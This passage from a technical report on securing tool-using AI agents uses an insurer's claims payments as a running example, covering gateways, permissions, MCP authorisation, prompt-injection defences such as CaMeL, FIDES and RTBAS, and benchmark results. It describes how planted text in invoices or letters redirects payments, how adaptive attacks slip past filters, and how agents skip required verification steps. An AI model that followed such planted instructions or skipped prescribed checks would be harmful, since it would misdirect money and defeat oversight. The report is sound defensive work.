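
- an instruction hidden in outside content, with a false source label
- a user's instruction lost in compaction
- a memory that had lost the limits of its source
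- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old calculations on the model's server
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted data

They compared four ways of logging and checking the runs.

| Logging scheme | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Causes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
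| State transfers, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, full scheme | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full scheme located 118 of the 120 causes. The only causes that ordinary code missed were lost instructions containing no names or numbers it could match. Links between pieces of information mattered most. The scheme located only 48.3% of causes without them, compared with 65.0% without the records of approvals and server state, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

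The median time to write a record, excluding model calls, was 12 to 82 millionths of a second, depending on the kind of transfer.

The experiment shows that the records work for the faults they were designed to catch. Shah and Kathrotia tested their own design on faults they chose themselves. A log of tool calls is unlikely to locate a fault inside the agent's memory, and none of the six kinds of fault was an ordinary mistake such as misreading an invoice.

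A test with faults chosen by others would be more convincing. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 runs from five systems, with ten types of fault, including corrupted tool results and tasks sent to the wrong agent.

### Rules that nobody could check afterwards

The insurer can also search its stored runs for broken rules if the logs contain what the rules refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), the replay study mentioned earlier, found few approvals and no timestamps in logs from three security benchmarks, not from live systems. Approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge.

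The general rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. Because AgentDojo's logs recorded no approvals, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs in its banking tasks. Nobody could check from these logs whether an approval covered a particular payee and amount. Rules about time were also impossible to check, such as those requiring consent to share data to be less than 24 hours old or forbidding three commands to a device within six hours.

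The logs did support one rule that was more precise, which flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks detected from 79.2% to 70.0%.

In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start of each run and cannot approve anything later, so adding an approval field to its logs would not have helped. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests in which the agent must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the change. An insurer's log can therefore show whether agents respected an approval step only if the insurer's process includes one.

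### Manual reading, model diagnosis and replay

Reading a log manually is slow, but a person can draw on knowledge that is not in the log. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per trace, and each took 30 to 40 minutes. Readers typically struggle to decide which of several mistakes mattered, and the experts who labelled Who&When often disagreed about this at first.

A model is much faster. On the hand-built system's logs in Who&When, a model used about 17,000 tokens to read a whole log at once and about 88,000 to go through it step by step. DeFA needs about nine model calls per run. Models often mistake a visible symptom for the cause, and they become less accurate as runs get longer. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can also reach different conclusions from the same information.

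Even unreliable diagnoses can reveal a pattern across many failures. All three of the original Who&When methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures, although they usually got the step wrong. The insurer could use such a method on hundreds of failures to decide which agent to improve first. A person should check the diagnosis when a single claim is in dispute.

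Replay tests a suspected cause directly. Jaineet Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model decide that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and counts the failures. The insurer might get these results:

| Step decided again | Wrong payments in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| 2: read the garage's name | 2 |
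| 3: read the total | 2 |
| 5: write the note | 19 |
| 40: make the payment | 20 |

Repeating step 2 seems to help only because the agent then reads the total again. The tool therefore picks the latest step that makes a clear difference, which here is step 3.

Replaying every step takes a lot of computing. Running the process to the end 20 times from each of the 40 steps would take about 16,400 model calls, if every step needed one call and the runs kept their length. Testing only steps 3, 5 and 40 would take 1,500. The insurer could therefore use a model to suggest likely causes and replay only from those steps.

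Replay can also mislead when two mistakes are jointly responsible. Suppose the wrong payment goes out only if one agent misreads the invoice and another skips a check. Repeating either step would prevent most failures, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to divide responsibility between the steps. In a synthetic test with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91, and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing. The method has been checked only on synthetic cases, and it does not handle tools with real side effects.

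### Whether diagnosis reduces later failures

There is some evidence that better diagnosis improves agents' later performance. When three agent systems received diagnoses from *AgenTracer* over three rounds of attempts, their performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Poor feedback can do harm. Feedback from another method, which used GPT-4.1, lowered one system's accuracy by 5.5% in the third round.

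Deng and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to new tasks. They used Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent, and replaced its analysis of failures with DeFA. The agents learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks and then attempted 100 others. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original analysis in all four combinations of model and starting instructions. In the best case, failures fell from 37 to 22 out of 100. With only 100 test tasks, the smaller gains could partly be due to chance.

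Neither study followed a system in live use. To find out whether its own diagnoses help, the insurer would have to compare how often the same kind of failure occurs before and after each fix.

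## Deciding which tool calls an agent may make

The insurer can diagnose a wrong payment only after the money has gone, so to prevent one it has to check the agent's tool call before it runs. It can do this with a tool gateway, a program that receives every call from the agent before it reaches a tool. The agent has no bank credentials and can only send the gateway a payment request.

### One payment through the gateway

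Suppose a garage has replaced a claimant's windscreen and sent an invoice for €480. At 14:32 Novak, the claims manager, tells the agent to pay it. When the agent proposes the payment, the gateway takes five steps:

1. *Identify the agent and the user.* The gateway confirms that the call comes from claims agent 2 and that the agent is working for Novak.
2. *Check the arguments.* It compares the amount and the account number with the policy for this payment.
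3. *Issue a credential.* If the call passes, the gateway creates a credential that works only for this payment and soon expires.
4. *Run the call in isolation.* A separate process uses the credential to contact the bank and can reach nothing else.
5. *Record the decision.* The gateway stores the call, the rule that allowed or refused it, and the bank's reply. It records refusals too, since a series of them may be the first sign of a fault or an attack.

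The policy could read as follows:

The agent may call *pay invoice* if the amount is €500 or less, the payment goes to the garage's account on file, no payment has yet been made under this permission, and the time is before 14:42. It may not make any other payment.

| Condition | What the gateway consults | A call it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| At most €500 | The amount in the call | €4,800, after the agent misreads the decimal point |
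| Payee on file | The insurer's list of garages | A payment to a new account number printed on the invoice |
| Once | A counter in the gateway's database | A second payment, after the bank's reply to the first gets lost |
| Within ten minutes | The gateway's clock | A payment the next day, when the agent finds the old instruction in its history |

Ordinary code can check all four conditions, but only if the agent cannot change the information the conditions rely on. An agent that can edit the list of garages could replace a garage's account number and then make a payment that passes the checks.

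The counter is the hardest part to get right. Single-use credentials cannot replace it, because the gateway might issue a new one each time the agent retries. The gateway should update the count before it contacts the bank. If the gateway crashes between these two steps, the garage may have to wait for its money, but the insurer will not pay twice.

A payment can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. The agent could pay €480 on an invoice for €48, or pay for a windscreen that nobody replaced. It could make ten payments of €480 under ten separate permissions. The insurer therefore also needs to check each payment against the invoice and limit the daily total.

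### Whose permissions apply

A gateway that checks only the agent's permissions can let people exceed their own. Suppose claims agent 2 can pay up to €5,000, and a trainee who can approve only €200 asks it to pay €3,000. The payment is within the agent's limit, so it goes through. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists it among the typical weaknesses of agents that use tools.

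The remedy is delegated identity, in which each request names both the agent and the person it is working for. The gateway allows only what both may do, which for the trainee means payments up to €200. The same limit applies when one agent passes work to another, and ordinary code can confirm that the second agent's permissions are a subset of the first's.

Permissions should also end when the user withdraws the instruction they depend on. If Novak tells the agent to leave the windscreen for now but continue with the other invoices, the gateway should cancel only the windscreen payment. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of a system that records which permissions depend on which part of the user's instructions. In those tests, the system made agents' actions safer and improved their success at the tasks.

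### Allowlists and credentials

An allowlist names the tools that an agent can call, and the gateway blocks calls to any others. The windscreen task needs tools for reading the claim, looking up the garage and paying, but none for deleting files or editing bank details.

An allowlist of tools is too coarse by itself, because an agent with the payment tool could pay any amount to anyone. According to an audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, three agent frameworks controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked argument values by default. An insurer that builds on such a framework has to add the €500 limit itself.

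Some products offer finer rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes three kinds. Allow rules let a call run without approval, ask rules require confirmation, and deny rules block it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, so a broad allow rule cannot override a specific deny rule.

The credential in step 3 can be a capability token, which states what its holder may do. For the windscreen, it would contain the tool, the payee, the maximum amount, the expiry time, the number of uses and a cryptographic signature. If anyone changes €500 to €5,000, the signature no longer matches and the payment system rejects the token. The gateway should send the token directly to the payment process and keep it out of the prompt, so that the model cannot reveal it.

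### Sandboxes and pinned descriptions

A sandbox limits the damage if a tool itself is faulty or an attacker has tampered with it. A payment process, for example, needs to connect to the bank but doesn't need access to medical reports or the rest of the internet.

The insurer has to check what its sandbox covers. The University of Vermont warns its staff and students that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not restrict everything the agent reads, and says that assuming it does is the most common mistake. Yan (2026) found in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that a list of permitted internet domains in Claude Code blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a stricter setting.

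Tool descriptions need protection because the model reads them as part of its prompt. An outside tool's operator could change its description after the insurer has approved it and add instructions to the agent. A gateway can pin the description by storing a hash or signature of the approved version and refusing calls if the current text differs. Pinning detects changes, but someone still has to read the original description and decide whether to trust it.

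### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version came out on 28 July 2026.

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the standard that websites use when they ask someone to let an app into their account. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, describes three roles. The agent or the application that hosts it is the client, the tool provider runs an MCP server, and a separate authorisation server deals with the user and issues access tokens. Access to a payment tool would work roughly like this:

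1. The client asks the MCP server for access. The server should reply with the scopes it requires, meaning the kinds of access, so that the client does not request more than it needs.
2. The client obtains an ID from the authorisation server. Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), it can register in advance, publish a document that describes it, or register automatically. WorkOS notes that the last method is now deprecated.
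3. The authorisation server asks the user for consent if necessary. It then issues a short-lived token that names the one MCP server where it is valid.
4. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it before doing anything.

The July version of the Model Context Protocol makes it harder to use a credential with the wrong server. Clients must store each credential under the name of the authorisation server that issued it and must not use it with any other, according to the protocol's list of changes (2026). If the authorisation server changes, they must register again. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that clients must also check the issuer's name whenever a reply includes it.

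These rules cover only part of what the gateway does. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so some servers may not use it. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), already described the client as making requests on behalf of the owner of an account or data, but that does not identify which of the insurer's agents made a request. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a review of the draft by the security vendor Tigera, points out that the specification does not cover agent identity, delegation, audit or the authorisation of individual requests. A token with a scope for payments could therefore be valid for a payment of €480 or €48,000, so the insurer still needs its own policy on amounts and payees.

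### Rules written only in the prompt

Novak could instead write "never pay more than €500" in the agent's instructions. This takes almost no effort and often works. Yan cites an experiment in which agents never went beyond their task when one sentence defined its scope, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed it. But this approach depends on the instruction staying in the prompt, and compaction often drops such instructions. Even when the instruction is there, the model may misread it or follow a planted one instead.

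Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's finding that 84% to 96% of security rules in instruction files had no matching control. Yan examined 481 public files containing developers' instructions for Claude Code. A search for words such as "must" and "never" produced 4,661 candidate rules, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model was also used to assess whether Claude Code's documentation described a built-in control that could enforce each rule. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidates.

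The study measured whether a suitable control existed, not whether developers had turned it on or whether agents broke the rules. The range reflects how closely a control had to match a rule. Under Yan's preferred standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including any condition or required approval, and 95.6% of the rules had no such control. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own code, which Yan did not count. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files.

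A deny rule can block a particular command, such as the one that publishes a software package, but no built-in control could enforce a ban on committing passwords, because that requires reading the files. Similarly, a gateway can easily apply a limit of €500, but "do not pay suspicious invoices" requires judgement. The wording of a rule does not show whether it is easy to enforce, and neither Claude Code nor the file warns developers when nothing enforces it.

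### Progent

Writing a policy by hand for every payment would take longer than making the payment. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request, and ordinary code to enforce it. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on the call's arguments. Prohibitions take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The agent may not know at the start which tools it will need, so Progent can change the policy during a run. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically if

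A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that can compare all possible calls without listing them, decides which case applies.

For the windscreen, the first policy might allow the agent only to read the claim and look up the garage. After reading the invoice, Progent proposes adding the payment tool, a change that needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the garage's account, Progent limits payments to that account without needing approval. If text hidden in the invoice then causes the policy-writing model to add another account, the solver detects that this expands the policy, and someone has to approve it.

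Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers use outside text to try to misdirect the agent. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and reduced task success more.

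These tests approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from enforcing policies that the model had written well. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark to zero, so the insurer should write its permanent limits itself and let a model add only the details of each task.

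The main tests used GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Claude Sonnet 4, a somewhat newer model, was harder to misdirect even without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task already requires, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate garage over another. When it runs as a separate gateway, it also cannot check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through the gateway.

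### SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the protection inside the harness. It sorts tools into five risk levels: reading, writing, running programs, using the network and destroying data. At the start of a session, each permitted tool gets a signed token with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The harness also checks a signature on each tool's description before every call.

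Other parts of SafeHarness filter incoming text and judge whether a proposed call is safe. If they confirm an attack, the system restores the last saved state and withdraws the riskiest level of tools. After further attacks, it withdraws more levels until the agent can only read. The agent regains one level after a series of safe actions, for example five.

Lin and colleagues ran three types of agent on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, with and without attacks. The results below are for DeepSeek-Chat, one of the two models they used.

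| Type of agent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, safety rules in the prompt | Attack success, SafeHarness | Tasks answered, no defence | Tasks answered, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent that stores skills in memory | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

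Safety rules in the prompt helped, and SafeHarness helped about twice as much. But SafeHarness still let through between a fifth and two-fifths of attacks, which is far too many for an agent that can move money.

The last two columns are a poor measure of useful work, because any meaningful response counts as an answer and agents should refuse most tasks in the full benchmark. The share of attacked tasks that agents completed safely is a better measure, and it rose from 45.6% to 67.5% for the single agent.

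SafeHarness's higher attack rates do not show that it is worse than Progent, because Lin and colleagues also tampered with the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's memory, whereas Shi and colleagues assumed the request was honest. The SafeHarness tests also used simulated tools and a language model to judge the results. The figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how much the tokens or signed descriptions contributed.

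### Enforcing the order of steps

Checking calls one at a time does not ensure that the agent makes all the calls it should. The insurer's procedure might require the agent to confirm that the policy was in force and check the garage before paying. The agent could skip both checks and still pay the right amount to the right garage.

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models written procedures from 13 areas of business and measured how often they reached correct answers while skipping prescribed tools. In the most striking case, company verification, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the model used none of the prescribed verification tools. Across 12 areas, correct answers from runs that skipped most of the expected tools made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs.

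They then moved the procedure from the prompt to an MCP server that releases one instruction at a time. The model carries out the instruction, reports what it did and found, and receives the next one. It cannot see later steps. The reports form a log of the run.

The share of runs that reached a correct answer without the expected steps fell to 0.2–0.3%. The share that used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model, but half is a low standard for a safety procedure. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used every expected tool, the share fell for two of the four models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. They caution that the benchmark has no reliable list of the tools each task needs.

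Delivering the steps separately cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. The smallest model's share of correct answers backed by the expected steps rose by 6.5 percentage points, mainly because it no longer had to work out the procedure from a long document. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points for the three larger models. The biggest losses were in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead. In video classification, one such procedure, the share of correct answers backed by the expected steps fell by an average of 21.6 points.

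The server moves on when the model reports that it has finished a step, and the report could be wrong. For steps that matter, the gateway can check its own record instead. It could refuse the windscreen payment unless a call to the policy database in the same run had returned "in force" for that claim. The agent could then do the rest of the work in any order, which would probably avoid many of the drawbacks of a fixed sequence.

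### Human approval and false alarms

People need to review some decisions but cannot review all of them. Suppose the insurer's agents make 10,000 calls in a month, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

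Staff get about 209 alerts, with 21 false alarms for every real alert. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes more than ten hours, and a reviewer who sees so few real alerts may start approving without reading.

A monitor that caught every harmful call would hardly change the share of alerts that are real, which would be 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would help much more, since roughly a third of the 29 or so alerts would then be real.

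Fixed limits also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. The gateway can refuse a payment to an unknown account, or let the agent read a claim, without asking anyone. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval.

How much protection those approvals would add depends on the people giving them. Shi and colleagues simulated two extremes on AgentDojo: 1.0% of attacks succeeded when the user accepted every change, and none did when a careful reviewer removed any inappropriate permission. The simulations did not measure how often real staff would approve a bad request, so the insurer should measure this itself, for example by adding a few test requests that staff ought to reject.

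An approval should apply to exact values. If Novak agrees to "pay the garage", the agent could still choose the wrong amount or account. The approval screen should show both next to the invoice, and the gateway should require a new approval if either changes. The system should also define what happens after a refusal. In Claude Code, if the user refuses and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues working. If the user refuses in the main conversation without commenting, the agent's turn ends.

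### Staging and undo

Staging delays the effect of the agent's decision. The gateway could hold all payments until 17:00, check them together and then release them. Checking them together would expose ten payments of €480 to the same garage, each of which looks normal on its own. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding outside actions for checks reduced irreversible mistakes, but staging also makes every honest claimant wait.

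The insurer can save checkpoints of its own systems and restore them to undo an agent's changes. Deleting the agent's latest messages from the conversation does not reverse its changes to files. A checkpoint can do very little about changes outside the insurer's systems.

| Action | What the insurer can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Edit a claim file | Restore the saved version |
| Add a payment to the 17:00 batch | Cancel it before release |
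| Send a payment | Ask the bank or the garage to return the money |
| Submit a form on another company's website | Ask that company to cancel it |
| Send an email | Send a correction |
| Reveal a claimant's medical details | Limit further spread, but not make anyone forget them |

The insurer can use this table to decide where to require approval or staging. How dangerous a tool sounds is a poor guide, because deleting a claim file does little harm if there is a backup, while a message sent to the wrong person can be impossible to take back. Yet SafeHarness withdraws destructive tools first and leaves network tools, which could send such a message, available until a further escalation.

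## Keeping untrusted content out of tool calls

The gateway can restrict garage payments to accounts on file, but claimants change banks, so an agent that settles claims sometimes has to pay an account the insurer has never used. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway on simulated banking tasks. The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that would have helped an attacker, but also one legitimate first payment to a new payee. If the insurer relaxes the rule to allow new accounts, anyone who can get a document into a claim file can try to choose which account is paid.

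### Why permission is not enough

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The manager's request, the insurer's rules and a claimant's letter all end up in the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. An attacker can therefore give the agent instructions by writing something it will read, without breaking into any system.

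Limits on tools help much less when planted text leaves the task the same and changes only one value, such as the account to be paid. The agent and Novak are both entitled to pay the claim, so a payment to the wrong account can pass every permission check. Kodathala acknowledges that confirming the user's identity does not stop an injection that stays within that user's authority.

Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions, but they still sometimes follow them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks across 13 leading models, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent research has converged on enforcing rules outside the model instead of training it to refuse. Several of the resulting systems use information-flow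 control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts where it may go. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical version of this idea in 1976.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records who could have written or altered a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for combining them. If z is made from x and y, then

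writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the agent summarises a medical report written by a doctor and a repair invoice written by a garage. The claims team may read both documents, but the doctor and the garage may each read only their own. Either the doctor or the garage could have influenced the summary, and only the claims team may read it.

Many systems use two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted. By default, a model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell exactly which parts the model used.

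Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to call the tool, and any argument that the policy names, must come only from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

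The insurer would use the trusted-action policy for payments. The permitted-flow policy would stop the agent from emailing a medical report to a garage.

### A letter with a new bank account

Suppose Novak tells the agent to settle claim 5512. The account on file ends in 4417, but the claim includes an uploaded letter that gives a new account ending in 9032. The agent proposes this payment:

| Argument | Value | Source | Label | Label required |
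|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5512 | Novak's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Amount | €1,900 | The assessor's decision, in the insurer's database | Trusted | Trusted |
| Payee | Account ending 9032 | The uploaded letter | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Payment reference | "Rear bumper" | The uploaded claim form | Untrusted | Any |

The payee argument inherits the letter's untrusted label, so the gateway refuses the payment. The refusal does not depend on whether the letter looks fraudulent, so an attacker gains nothing by wording it more convincingly. If the letter is genuine, an employee can call the claimant on the number already on file and enter the confirmed account in the database, which the agent can then use as a trusted source.

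The check uses the same kind of information as a provenance record, but uses it during the run instead of afterwards. It works only if the harness tracks where each argument came from. In an ordinary agent, the letter is in the prompt with everything else, so every later output is untrusted, and the gateway would have to refuse even a payment to the old account.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces task completion. Without any attack, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of a set of banking tasks, but only 37.5% with label checks. CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS are each designed to stop labels from spreading this far.

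### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. For claim 5512, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads Novak's request and writes a short program: find the payee's account, look up the amount, pay.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, a second model reads the letter and returns a value. This model has no tools.
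4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call.

The letter cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The letter can still supply a false account number, so the insurer also needs the payee check.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that CaMeL's program has to be written in a restricted version of Python, in which the model cannot define its own functions. Kolluri and colleagues add that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for a request such as "read the letter and do whatever it requires".

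### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. The harness labels messages, tool calls and results. If a result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, for example to file the letter with the claim. It can also have an isolated model extract something from the letter, which produces another untrusted variable. If the main model needs to read the letter itself, it can open the variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted and the gateway blocks later payments.

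The agent can also ask the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the letter mentions a new account, yes or no. A hostile letter could still cause a wrong answer, but a one-word answer is unlikely to carry a planted instruction. The insurer's policy could therefore let the agent act on the answer, for instance by opening a task for staff to call the claimant.

### RTBAS

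*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates which parts of the history the next step needs. One version does this with a language model, and another with a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

The harness combines the labels of the parts that the screener selects. It then hides everything with a more restrictive label and lets the agent choose its next action. If the policy does not allow a call with the combined label, a person must confirm it.

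If the screener marks the letter as irrelevant to the payment, the harness hides it, the agent pays the account on file, and the call counts as trusted. If the screener selects the letter, Novak has to confirm the payment. A mistake by the screener can cause unnecessary confirmations or hide something the agent needs, but it cannot get untrusted text past the policy. The claimant's money might still go to a closed account if the screener wrongly excludes the letter.

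### Guarantees and assumptions

| | CaMeL | FIDES | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model sees | The user's request | Trusted data and variable names, unless it opens a variable | The history, except parts with more restrictive labels than the screener allows |
| If the next step depends on untrusted text | The plan cannot adapt | The agent can get a short answer, or open the variable and lose access to some tools | A person confirms the call |
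| Main source of failed tasks | A rigid plan | Misuse of variables, and blocked calls | Hidden information, and calls that nobody confirms |

If the labels and policies are right, all three systems can stop a planted instruction from causing a forbidden call, however an attacker words it. They all assume that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions can be trusted, so an insurer still needs to pin the descriptions.

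Costa and colleagues' proof about confidentiality covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from its actions. If the agent contacts a specialist only when a medical file mentions an old injury, anyone who sees the contact learns that the file mentions one. A rule to prevent such inferences would block nearly every outgoing message after the agent had read anything confidential.

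### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. In each test, the agent does an ordinary task that involves reading data with planted instructions to carry out one of these goals. AgentDojo then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's instructions.

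The table gives Costa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
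| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data prevented most attacks, and the checks prevented the rest. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same checks, and this lead doubled with o1, a stronger model. The attack counts exclude cases that AgentDojo wrongly scored as successful attacks, such as when the agent attempted a forbidden call but the policy blocked it.

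The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but an insurer can't label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4o. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated their policy, and under attack the agent completed less than 2% fewer tasks than it did without a defence. When there was no attack, it completed 10% fewer tasks with the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. Slack tasks had the lowest completion rates, 22% and 33%, because many require acting on the contents of untrusted websites. The tests skipped every call that needed confirmation, so the agent could have completed some of these tasks with a careful human reviewer. RTBAS also roughly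 doubled the cost and running time of banking tasks.

Odersky and colleagues reproduce results for CaMeL with two models. With o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and task completion ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in the office environment. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about half the tasks in three environments but only 1.4% in travel. An insurer that changes models therefore cannot assume that a defence will reduce task completion by the same amount as before.

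### Newer models and adaptive attacks

These tests used fixed attack texts, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using both AgentDojo's standard attack and attacks that adapt to the defence. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which are newer than those in the earlier studies but not the strongest available. The study did not test FIDES or RTBAS.

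Filters that look for suspicious text did badly against adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, one filter stopped all the standard attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent, which enforces task-specific limits on tool calls. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. CaMeL tracks where values come from, so rewording an attack does not help the attacker if its policies are correct. But it reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

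Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the standard attack in only 0.3% of cases. Almost any defence would look effective in that test, so an insurer should compare results on its own model with and without the defence.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

The trade-off is worst when a document has to determine what the agent does. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this category, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were intended. The agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocked the payment once the agent had read the file.

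Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. The user might give every detail, leave some values open ("pay the bill in this file"), or leave the action open ("do everything on my to-do list"). With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types.

An insurer can reduce this risk by making requests more specific. If Novak asks the agent to "pay the assessed amount to the account on file", the request sets both the amount and the account, so the agent doesn't need to take either from the letter. "Handle whatever came in today" lets the people who sent the documents determine almost everything the agent does. For requests that broad, the insurer could let the agent sort the documents and propose actions, but not carry them out.

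### Exceptions made by people

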